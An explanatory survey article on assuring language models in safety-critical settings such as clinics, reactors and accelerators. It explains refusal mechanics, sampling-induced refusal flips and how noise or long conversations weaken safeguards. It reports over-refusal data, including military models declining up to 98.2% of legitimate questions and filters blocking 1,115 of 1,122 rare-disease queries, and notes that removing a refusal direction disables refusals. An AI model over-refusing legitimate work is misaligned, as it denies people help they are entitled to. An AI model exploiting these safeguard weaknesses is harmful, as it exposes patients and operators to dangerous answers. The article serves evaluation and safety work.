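# Language models in safety-critical use: assurance when refusals are unreliable

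## Safety-critical systems, language models and the meaning of refusal

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most of their mistakes waste a few minutes of someone's time, but since about 2025, staff in clinics, nuclear laboratories and accelerator control rooms have been trying them on work in which a wrong answer can injure a person or wreck a machine. Anyone who wants to introduce a new part in such a place must first show, with evidence, that it is safe enough, a process engineers call *assurance*.

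Developers base part of their safety claims for language models on *refusal*, in which the model declines a request because fulfilling it would be unsafe or forbidden. This safeguard doesn't work every time. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the same model declined a request on one occasion and fulfilled it on the next. Most of these measurements used open models, which anyone can download, with about 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models are small by current standards, and the results may not hold to the same extent for the strongest models.

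### The words safety engineers use

A steam boiler can illustrate the vocabulary. It is a *safety-critical system*, meaning one whose failure can cause death, injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. Steam pressure above what the shell can withstand is a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm, here by making an explosion possible. A switch that cuts the burner when the pressure passes a limit performs a *safety function*, an action the system must perform to prevent a hazard or to reach a safe state. The *safe state* is a condition in which the boiler cannot cause the harm in question, here with the burner off and the pressure falling. Each time the switch has to work is a *demand*.

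A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The boiler's safety case would rest on strength calculations for the shell, test records for the switch and a schedule of inspections. If the owner moves the boiler from a basement to a ship, he has to make the argument again for the new setting.

The same terms apply to a nuclear reactor. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) works with a design in which a reactor protection system monitors power, temperature, pressure and coolant flow. When a reading goes out of bounds, the system moves control drums and a shutdown rod to stop the chain reaction. That is the safety function, and the shut-down reactor is the safe state.

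A refusal resembles a safety function in which the demand is a dangerous request and the safe state would be a reply with nothing dangerous in it. But shutting down is not safe in every system. A needless boiler shutdown leaves a building cold for an hour, whereas an aircraft has no safe state to go to if the pilot needlessly shuts down both engines. Whether a language model can safely refuse depends on who is asking and what happens to them without an answer.

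### Advising, drafting, acting

How much a refusal matters also depends on what else could prevent the model's output from causing harm. A model may advise a person who makes the decision, produce engineering documents or code that others check, or act on equipment or patients in real time.

Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to add an advisory tool called AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, to its clinicians' record-keeping software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians and 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one fewer in every 14 visits. No patient-safety report described the advice actively causing harm.

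In this role, a wrong output causes harm when a clinician follows it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) relays a study of an advisory system in sixteen Kenyan clinics. The system's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of encounters contained an actively harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable medicine or the omission of an important diagnosis. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, fully or in part, in 59% of those cases, or roughly one in 22 of all encounters. Follow-up did not confirm any patient injuries, but clinician review is a weaker safeguard than "the doctor decides" implies, because more than half of the harmful advice got through.

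When a language model drafts safety documents, more time passes between a mistake and the harm it causes. In early 2026, Sinha Roy and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research site, had a Microsoft tool running GPT-4o write the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a test facility for small reactors. The design document limits leakage from the containment building, the shell that keeps radioactive material in, to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The draft gave 10,500, which no source document supports. It also described boric-acid control and an emergency core cooling system, which belong to other kinds of reactor. If reviewers miss the wrong limit, someone could test a leaky building against it years later and pass it.

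The laboratory's reviewers caught these errors, and its safety analysts still estimated that the draft would save about half the writing time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the leak limit right from the same prompt, so the old model's figure of 10,500 is little evidence of how newer models perform.

The Accelerator Assistant uses a language model to act on equipment. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory runs it at its Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. A physicist types a request in plain English, and the model turns it into a plan and then into scripts. The model runs either on a computer in the control-room network or at an outside provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In one trial the scripts opened and closed magnet gaps around the ring while measuring the size of the beam. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025)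 warn in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* that one incorrect magnet setting can cause beam loss or hardware damage, and that any interruption means losing at least half an hour. An operator therefore has to approve every command that changes a setting.

Other accelerator teams also avoid relying on language models for safety. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, recommends that staff treat such a system as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". *Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform where Claude Sonnet 4.6 starts scans, but device controllers and separate safety systems are responsible for protecting people and hardware.

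The nearest thing to a language model that treats patients is an AI system in Utah that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state allowed the company Doctronic to use it for this in January 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system covered 192 drugs at launch, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. A wrong output here is a renewal for someone who should have stopped taking the drug. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt because of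 this risk, citing side effects and drug interactions. Utah kept the programme and said in an update about three months in that it had received no report of a serious safety incident.

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal Doctronic's system recommended. As long as that holds, the system only advises, but the company expects to move to full automation. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) lays out a timetable for that change in a second Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's software writes first prescriptions for acne creams. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, then reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. From then on, a physician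 reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A model can therefore pass from advising to acting without being changed, and its bad answers can then reach the pharmacy before a physician has seen them.

### Three ways of not answering

In a hypothetical but plausible example, a hospital runs a language model on its own hardware as a medication assistant, and nurses ask it questions by voice.

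A nurse whose patient can't swallow asks how to crush a slow-release morphine tablet for the feeding tube. Crushing it would release many hours' worth of the drug at once, so the assistant should respond with a *refusal*. Another nurse asks whether an experimental drug is safe alongside a blood thinner, but the hospital's references contain nothing on the combination. Here the assistant should respond with an *abstention*, declining because it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer. A third wants to give more of a painkiller than the doctor prescribed. The assistant may have every relevant fact but not the authority to decide, so it should make a *hand-over*, passing the decision to a person or another system with that authority, in this case the doctor on call.

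A nurse might see the message "I can't help with that" in all of these cases. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, an essay from the evaluation group TAIRC, argues that using a single label for them hides why the system stopped. The reason matters because the remedies differ. A better drug database would prevent many abstentions but would not fix a refusal that fails.

In the Idaho trial, GPT-4o filled some gaps with values typical of gas-cooled reactors in general, and the experts rightly marked these as errors. Under one retrieval setting, however, the draft contained a placeholder stating that certain dimensions still needed to be confirmed from a named engineering report. Sinha Roy and colleagues count this abstention as a drop in quality, which it is for a finished document. But while a safety document is still being drafted, a placeholder seems much better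 than a plausible wrong number.

Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah provides a rare measurement of hand-over. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the remaining cases, the system called for more information or a closer check. Reviewing doctors thought this caution was justified 69% of the time and excessive 31%, Origo reports. Out of 100 requests, the doctors therefore disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals and found about nine hand-overs unnecessary. The sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so these figures are only a first indication.

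### Missed refusals and over-refusals

A *missed refusal* occurs when the model fulfils a request that it should have declined. An *over-refusal* occurs when it declines a legitimate one. In a chatbot for general use, the missed refusal is usually the dangerous error and the over-refusal an annoyance, which is how people who worry about AI safety tend to see them. In safety-critical work, an over-refusal can also be a serious danger.

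Suppose a patient's throat is closing after an allergic reaction, and a medic asks the assistant for the right dose of adrenaline. The assistant might refuse because the question mentions a powerful drug and a quantity. If it does, the refusal harms the patient by delaying treatment.

The best figures on over-refusal come from military tests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public and 3 military models on legitimate questions written by US Army and special-forces veterans, and found outright refusal rates as high as 98.2%. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test, found refusals rare: the highest rate among its 20 models was 1.7%, for Qwen 3 Next 80B. The gap probably has more to do with the choice of questions and models than with any settled fact about over-refusal. But the few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to fall on high-consequence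 questions, such as when the rules permit a soldier to engage or how to treat a detainee, so a low average refusal rate offers little reassurance.

Developers who try to reduce either missed refusals or over-refusals have to watch the other error too. The TAIRC essay cites OR-Bench, a 2024 test of 25 models, in which the models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. The correlation was 0.878, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. A model that declines everything never misses a refusal but is useless. An institution may still accept many over-refusals to avoid a few catastrophic answers, and the essay defends that choice where the stakes are high. The choice makes most sense when a nurse who gets a needless refusal can reach a pharmacist in a minute, and much less sense at night when nobody is on call.

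Whoever makes that choice needs both error counts. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) rightly requires monthly figures for accepted and denied renewals, along with how often a physician agreed with each.

### The hospital in numbers

The imaginary hospital's assistant receives 2,000 requests a day, and it should decline 1% of them. That makes 20 demands a day and 7,300 a year. The chance that a safety function fails when it is needed is its *probability of failure on demand*. If 1% of the assistant's refusals fail, the yearly count of dangerous answers is

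2,000 requests × 365 days × 0.01 to decline × 0.01 failing = 73.

In this case, a safeguard that works 99% of the time lets a dangerous answer through every five days on average, or about 73 times a year. A failure rate of 0.1% would let through about seven a year, and a rate of 10% would let through 730.

Over-refusals can arise from a much larger pool of requests, because 1,980 of the day's requests are legitimate. If the assistant wrongly declines 1% of those, nurses will meet about 20 needless refusals a day, or some 7,200 a year. Most will mean only an extra phone call, but a refusal during a cardiac arrest may do much more harm. Frequent needless refusals may also lead nurses to stop taking the assistant's refusals seriously.

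A nurse may notice that an answer is wrong, so not all of the 73 dangerous answers would injure someone. If nurses followed bad advice as often as the clinicians in the sixteen Kenyan clinics did, they would act on about 43 of the 73. That rate comes from different staff, a different system and a different kind of question, so 43 is only a rough estimate.

The two 1% figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy. Real figures are hard to find. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a systematic review of AI in medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting. The share of requests that the assistant should decline depends on the ward and its patients. The failure rate depends on the model and its *configuration*, which is everything else that determines the output in use, including the numerical format of the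 model's weights, the serving software, the hardware and the sampling settings. Because this hospital runs the model on its own machines, its staff choose most of the configuration.

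## How a model comes to refuse, and why the same request gets different answers

How often refusals fail depends on how a model comes to refuse, which starts long before the nurse asks how to crush the morphine tablet.

### From training to the first word

A language model starts as a *base model*, which can continue a passage of text but has little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and 68.6% of the replies were harmful. The version that Meta trained for chat gave no harmful replies.

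Two kinds of training account for most of this difference. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects example replies to sample requests, with refusals for the dangerous ones, and adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to write similar replies. In *preference training*, people or other models compare replies, and the developer makes the preferred kind more likely. Both methods only change which words are likely to follow a given request, and neither gives the model a list of forbidden requests to look up.

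The model writes its reply in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The serving software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. A reply to the nurse that begins "I'm sorry, but I" will probably continue with "can't help with that", while one that begins "To crush" will probably continue with instructions.

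Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", and the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety-trained models also seem to rely on such openings. The chat version opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and its token probabilities differed from the base model's mostly in the first few tokens.

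Little in training affects the reply beyond its opening words. People don't naturally write examples that start to give dangerous instructions and then refuse. In preference training, a model that always opens with an apology never goes on to produce the harmful words that would be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later words of a refusal follow almost automatically from the earlier ones, so the model learns little from them even when the training example contains the whole refusal. It also argues that strengthening the opening alone would not be enough, because replies can go wrong in the middle too.

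Later work has mostly confirmed that refusals come early. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of a reply. But the model's internal activity can indicate danger much later. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal grows stronger as a reply gets longer, although it is clear only when researchers insert a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model may therefore have the information needed to stop a dangerous reply but keep writing it.

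### One direction, and what later work corrected

A language model computes thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for each token it processes. These numbers fix a point in a space with as many dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to some property of the text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the activations that harmful and harmless instructions produce in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. When they removed the activations' component along that direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added the direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that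 yoga could be dangerous.

On this account, refusal depends on how much of a certain quantity a request produces, and some requests will produce an amount close to the threshold.

The single-direction account of refusal was too simple. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, each of which can cause refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. The second matters more for safety because it means a model can represent a request as harmful and still fulfil it.

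*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled those for replies that decline for lack of ability or information, so the difference between refusal and abstention has some basis inside the model. But pushing activations along any of these directions had much the same effect, reducing missed refusals while increasing over-refusals.

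Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may have another weak point. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked the refusal signal in models including R1-7B and R1-8B and found that it can drop just as the model starts writing. The paper links this drop to unsafe replies to harmful requests.

### Temperature, and why borderline requests flip

A model's operator can control how random the draw is by setting the *temperature*. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the software nearly always draws the highest-scoring token, while a high temperature narrows them, so it draws other tokens more often.

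Suppose that a reply can open in only two ways, with "I'm" (leading to a refusal) or "To" (leading to an answer). If the refusal's score is higher by a gap *g* and the temperature is *T*, the chance of drawing the answer is

1 / (1 + e^(g/T)).

The table compares a clearly dangerous request, where the refusal leads by 8, with a borderline one, where it leads by 1. These gaps are invented for the example.

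| Temperature | Chance of an answer, clear request | Chance of an answer, borderline request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1 in 380 billion | 3.4% |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 92,000 | 19% |
| 1.0 | about 1 in 3,000 | 27% |
| 2.0 | 1.8% | 38% |

If all of the hospital's 7,300 demands a year were as clear as the first request, the assistant would miss two or three refusals a year at a temperature of 1.0. If just one demand a day were as borderline as the second request, it would miss about 98 refusals on those 365 demands. The total therefore depends mostly on how many borderline requests the assistant gets, and an average refusal rate measured on obviously dangerous requests would hardly reflect them.

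At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, which engineers call *greedy decoding*. This makes replies more consistent but not more correct. If "To" scores even slightly higher than every other token, greedy decoding produces a missed refusal every time.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each safety-related prompt 100 times at each temperature to measure how many failures random sampling adds to those that would happen anyway. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0, so most of the failures remained at temperature zero. A companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), identifies the model as Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small open model. It also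 explains that "failure" includes gibberish as well as harmful replies, so these percentages are not pure rates of missed refusal.

### Larsen's study of 876 harmful requests

The most direct measurement of flips is in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), which tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model responded to each prompt under 20 sampling configurations, which combined four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). This produced 70,080 replies in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

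To express how consistent a model is on one prompt, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index:

SSI = (number of replies with the most common label) / (total number of replies).

One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. Its index, the share of replies with the most common label, is therefore 11/20, or 0.55. The index would be 1 if all twenty labels were identical and about a third if they were split evenly among the three types. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies have the same label.

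The index measures only consistency, so a prompt that a model answers dangerously 20 times out of 20 gets a perfect score of 1.

| Model | Prompts with any flip, all 20 configurations | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1.0 | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
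| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 11.8% |

Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts flipped at least once. These figures count a change from refusal to partial answer as a flip. When Larsen counted partial answers as full compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, and when he counted them as refusals, it fell to 11.4%. For the hospital, 17.8% is the more relevant figure, because a partial answer can still give the crushing instructions, even with a warning attached.

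Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered the average index from 0.977 to 0.942 but did not make the models comply more overall. The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0 (3.0%), perhaps because some of the more random replies were too incoherent to be useful.

Flips occur at temperature zero even though greedy decoding involves no random draw, partly because rounding differences in the graphics processors can change which token scores highest. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips occurred because the judge gave different labels to identical text. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also found that only 12 to 58% of greedy replies repeated exactly between runs, although just 1.0 to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed.

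Larsen also used Llama 3.1 8B to work out how many replies a tester should collect per prompt. A single reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies in 92.5% of cases, three replies in 95.1% and ten in 97.8%. He recommends at least three replies for a benchmark and at least ten before deciding whether to deploy. If the temperature is fixed, a tester needs one reply at 0, three at 0.3, and more than three at 0.7 or 1.0.

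These numbers set too low a bar for safety-critical use, because a tester who follows them learns only what the model *usually* does. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", and three samples will most likely give the same label. But a 5% chance of a missed refusal could be unacceptable in a hospital, and detecting it reliably takes far more than three samples.

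### Copyright, self-harm and the nurse's question

Stability varied widely with the subject of the request. Copyright requests were the least stable, with an average stability index of 0.568, and 89.3% of the 112 prompts counted as unstable. Self-harm requests were the most stable, with an average of 0.990 and no unstable prompts, though there were only 15 of them. Hacking requests averaged 0.862. Larsen sorted the prompts by keywords, so the categories are rough.

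His explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, whereas the line between fair quotation and forbidden copying is unclear. Prompts with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" were somewhat more stable, and prompts of several sentences were somewhat less stable, but both correlations were weak.

The models were steadiest on self-harm requests, where a life might be at stake, and less steady on copyright requests, which rarely lead to injury. But the requests that a hospital assistant should decline may look more like the copyright requests. The question about the morphine tablet contains no alarming word and comes from a professional with a good reason to ask, and crushing many other tablets is routine. This comparison is a guess, because Larsen's prompts were direct requests for harmful behaviour and did not test ordinary clinical questions. That uncertainty is a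 reason to measure the flip rate on the hospital's own requests rather than rely on the lower rate for self-harm.

### Refusal-gated decoding

Lowering the temperature is the simplest way to reduce flips, and Larsen recommends it for safety-critical work. But some uses need variety, such as creative writing or generating several solutions to a problem and comparing them. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, propose a method that keeps variety for ordinary requests and low-temperature refusals for dangerous ones.

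The method works because refusals can usually be recognized from their first few words. In one test, 87 of the 91 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5-7B began with "I'm sorry, but I". The software has the model write a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of refusal openings learned for that model. As soon as the text no longer matches any opening, the software discards it and samples a new reply at the high temperature. If the text keeps matching, the model finishes the greedy refusal, which goes to the user.

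Howard and colleagues tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on 2,650 prompts. At a temperature of 2.0, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals the models gave under greedy decoding, and the gated method preserved 98.3%. The gated method made a larger difference when prompts were repeated. With ordinary sampling, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model, got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. The gated method cut this to between 1.5% and 11.9%.

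For requests that the model doesn't refuse, this method raised the typical waiting time by only 2.2 to 4.3%, whereas writing out a full greedy reply first would nearly double it. A variant that also reads the model's activations at the end of the request added at most 0.5%. The variant works because these activations predict very accurately, before the model writes the first word of its reply, whether the greedy reply will be a refusal.

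Most of the remaining misses come from replies that deflect or refuse in words that are not on the list. The check missed about 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, and roughly a fifth of those became non-refusals at the high temperature. Gemma-4-12B had the lowest overall miss rate, at 0.79%.

The method would give the hospital little that setting the temperature to zero wouldn't. It preserves only the refusals that the model already gives under greedy decoding, so any request that greedy decoding wrongly fulfils still gets through. Howard and colleagues say that they offer measurements and no formal guarantee. The method would be useful if the hospital had a reason to run its assistant at a high temperature, but such a reason is hard to imagine for medication advice.

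### Repeated requests to larger models

There is less evidence on the leading commercial models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 15 plainly harmful biology requests, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times: Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times. GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 8 times and Mistral Large 3 only once, so a recent model from a large company may not refuse even plainly harmful requests.

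A perfect score on 75 trials is still statistically compatible with a missed-refusal rate of nearly 5%, which would mean about 360 dangerous answers a year at the hospital. And since the 15 requests were chosen to be unmistakable, the score is little evidence of how the model handles borderline ones.

Larger models still sometimes refuse a borderline request and sometimes answer it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts that a model had refused once, leaving out the clearly harmful ones, and asked each of them four more times. The replies included both refusals and answers for 10.1% of these prompts with Claude Opus 5, 15.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures depend heavily on how one counts replies on which the two LLM judges disagreed. Under other reasonable rules, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges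 from 1.1% to 29.1%, so Jordan advises against ranking the models by this measure. Most of the prompts were harmless, so the results mainly show that *over-refusals* are inconsistent, and don't show how often these models answer requests they should refuse.

Commercial models can also answer the same request differently at temperature zero. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. GPT-5.1 Chat declined in 6 of 20 runs and, in a later round, in 3 of 20. At temperature zero it still declined in some runs and gave a score in others. Claude Opus 4.1 declined in all 15 runs through its website but in none through its API, so how users access a model can affect refusals as much as which model they use.

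Many refusals by commercial models come from outside the model. The provider may run a separate *classifier*, a program that inspects the request and can block it before or during the reply. Jordan found that such a classifier made half of Claude Opus 5's refusals. Filtering by the provider also produced the perfect scores of the four Claude models in the test by Weidener and colleagues, so those scores are little evidence of what the models would have written without it.

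A block of this kind doesn't depend on which first word the model samples, so changing the temperature won't lift it. But it can wrongly stop many requests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that blocks stopped 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease questions before the model wrote a word. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items and Claude Fable 5 refused 80%, nearly always with a notice about forbidden cyber content.

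Filters can also react to trivial features of the wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. In one task, the filter refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure outcome came first.

The imaginary hospital runs its model on its own machines, so it has no provider's filter between the nurse and the model. Unless the hospital's staff install a filter, whether the assistant refuses depends entirely on the first words the model happens to generate.

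## Noise in the request: misheard speech, typing errors, long conversations and pressure

The first words of a model's reply depend on the text it receives, and on a busy ward this text often differs from what the nurse meant to ask, even without an attacker. A speech recogniser may drop a word, a tired nurse may misspell a drug, or the question may follow an hour of earlier conversation.

Such noise can cause a missed refusal in two ways. It can remove the part that made the request dangerous, so the model answers what looks like a harmless question. It can also change the wording in a way that makes the model less likely to refuse, even though the danger would still be obvious to any pharmacist who read the text. Better safety training could help in the second case but can do little in the first, because the model never receives the information it would need.

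### Misheard speech

The imaginary hospital's nurses speak to their assistant. Some models take in sound directly, but a hospital that runs an open text model would put a separate speech-recognition program in front of it. Engineers usually measure such a program by its *word error rate*:

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Here S is the number of words the program replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said.

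Suppose a nurse asks, "Can I crush this slow-release morphine tablet for the feeding tube?" That is 11 words if "slow-release" counts as one. If the speech recognition program drops either "this" or "slow-release", the error rate is 1/11, or about 9%. Losing "this" doesn't change the meaning, but without "slow-release" the question seems to be about an ordinary morphine tablet, which nurses can often crush, so the assistant may explain how to do it.

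A speech recogniser's overall error rate is a poor guide to safety. The hospital needs to know how often the program loses drug names, numbers, the word "not" and qualifiers such as "slow-release". An alarm can mask a word, and a colleague's voice from the next bed can add words about a different patient. Because recognisers choose real words, the transcript usually reads fluently and gives the model little sign of an error.

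Measurements of how misheard speech affects refusals are hard to find, so this account rests on how the parts work.

### Typing errors and abbreviations

A mistyped word usually splits into different tokens from the correct one. Models are trained on many misspellings and mostly recover the intended word, but the activations still change a little, which may change how much more likely a refusal is than other openings to the response.

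In the earlier example with invented scores and a temperature of 0.7, a typo that cut the refusal's lead on the borderline request from 1 to 0.5 would raise the chance of an answer from 19% to 33%. The same half-point cut in the refusal's lead on the clearly dangerous request would raise the chance from about 1 in 92,000 to about 1 in 45,000. Typing errors should therefore matter most for borderline requests, although this is a prediction, not a measured result.

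Abbreviations can leave little sign in the text that a request is dangerous. If a nurse types "crush MST for tube?", only the letter T indicates that the model should decline. In British hospitals, MST usually means a slow-release morphine tablet, while MS can mean morphine sulphate in general, or even magnesium sulphate.

A wrong letter can also produce the name of a drug that doesn't exist, in which case the assistant should abstain or ask what the nurse meant. Medical Economics (2025) describes a related test by researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York. They gave six models 300 simulated cases containing false medical details, and the models elaborated on the invented diseases, laboratory values or symptoms in up to 83% of cases. Cautionary prompts lowered the rate. The researchers didn't measure refusals, but their result suggests that a model may write confidently about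 a nonexistent drug when a typing error produces its name.

### Dialects and other languages

Developers typically have far more safety examples in English than in less common languages or dialects, so a dangerous request in one of these may resemble few of the requests the model learned to refuse. If the nurse speaks the request, an unfamiliar accent may also cause more speech recognition errors.

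The medical tests closest to this problem measured whether models recognized urgent cases, which is a safety behaviour but not refusal. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model on symptom descriptions in Japanese. The model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action in urgent cases. Nearly removing the randomness from its replies made them more reproducible, but the failures persisted. The result doesn't prove that the use of Japanese caused the errors.

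The intended reader can also matter within a single language. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* tested one model on 80 invented cases under three prompts, for a patient, a general physician and an orthopaedic specialist. The model did well on non-urgent cases under all three prompts. On urgent cases, it made safety-critical errors most often under the patient prompt, mainly by underestimating the urgency. A hospital that tests its assistant only with questions in a doctor's style could miss such errors.

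### Long conversations

A long conversation can weaken refusals, plausibly for several reasons. Safety training may contain mostly short exchanges. Dozens of helpful answers may make another one more likely. The fact that makes a request dangerous may be many messages back, and if the conversation is longer than the model can process at once, the software may remove that fact.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published no failure rate, but it had little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

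Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. It chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so reliability in ordinary use should be higher. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and judging replies is difficult. Clinicians who scored replies to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

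OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with danger that becomes clear only gradually. The company trained its models to use earlier warning signs and added "safety summaries", short notes that carry such signs from one conversation to the next. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in a summary could affect every conversation that uses it.

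These results concern distressed members of the public. A nurse's long conversation would be different, because she might keep it open for a 12-hour shift and ask about eight patients, and the assistant could then attribute one patient's allergy to another. Starting a new conversation for each patient would prevent most of these mix-ups, but it would also discard useful facts, so the nurse would have to repeat, for example, that the patient has a feeding tube.

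### Irrelevant and conflicting text

A safeguard can disappear when harmless text is added to a request. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for 960 replies. In one case, a 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the description gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, although the danger was the same.

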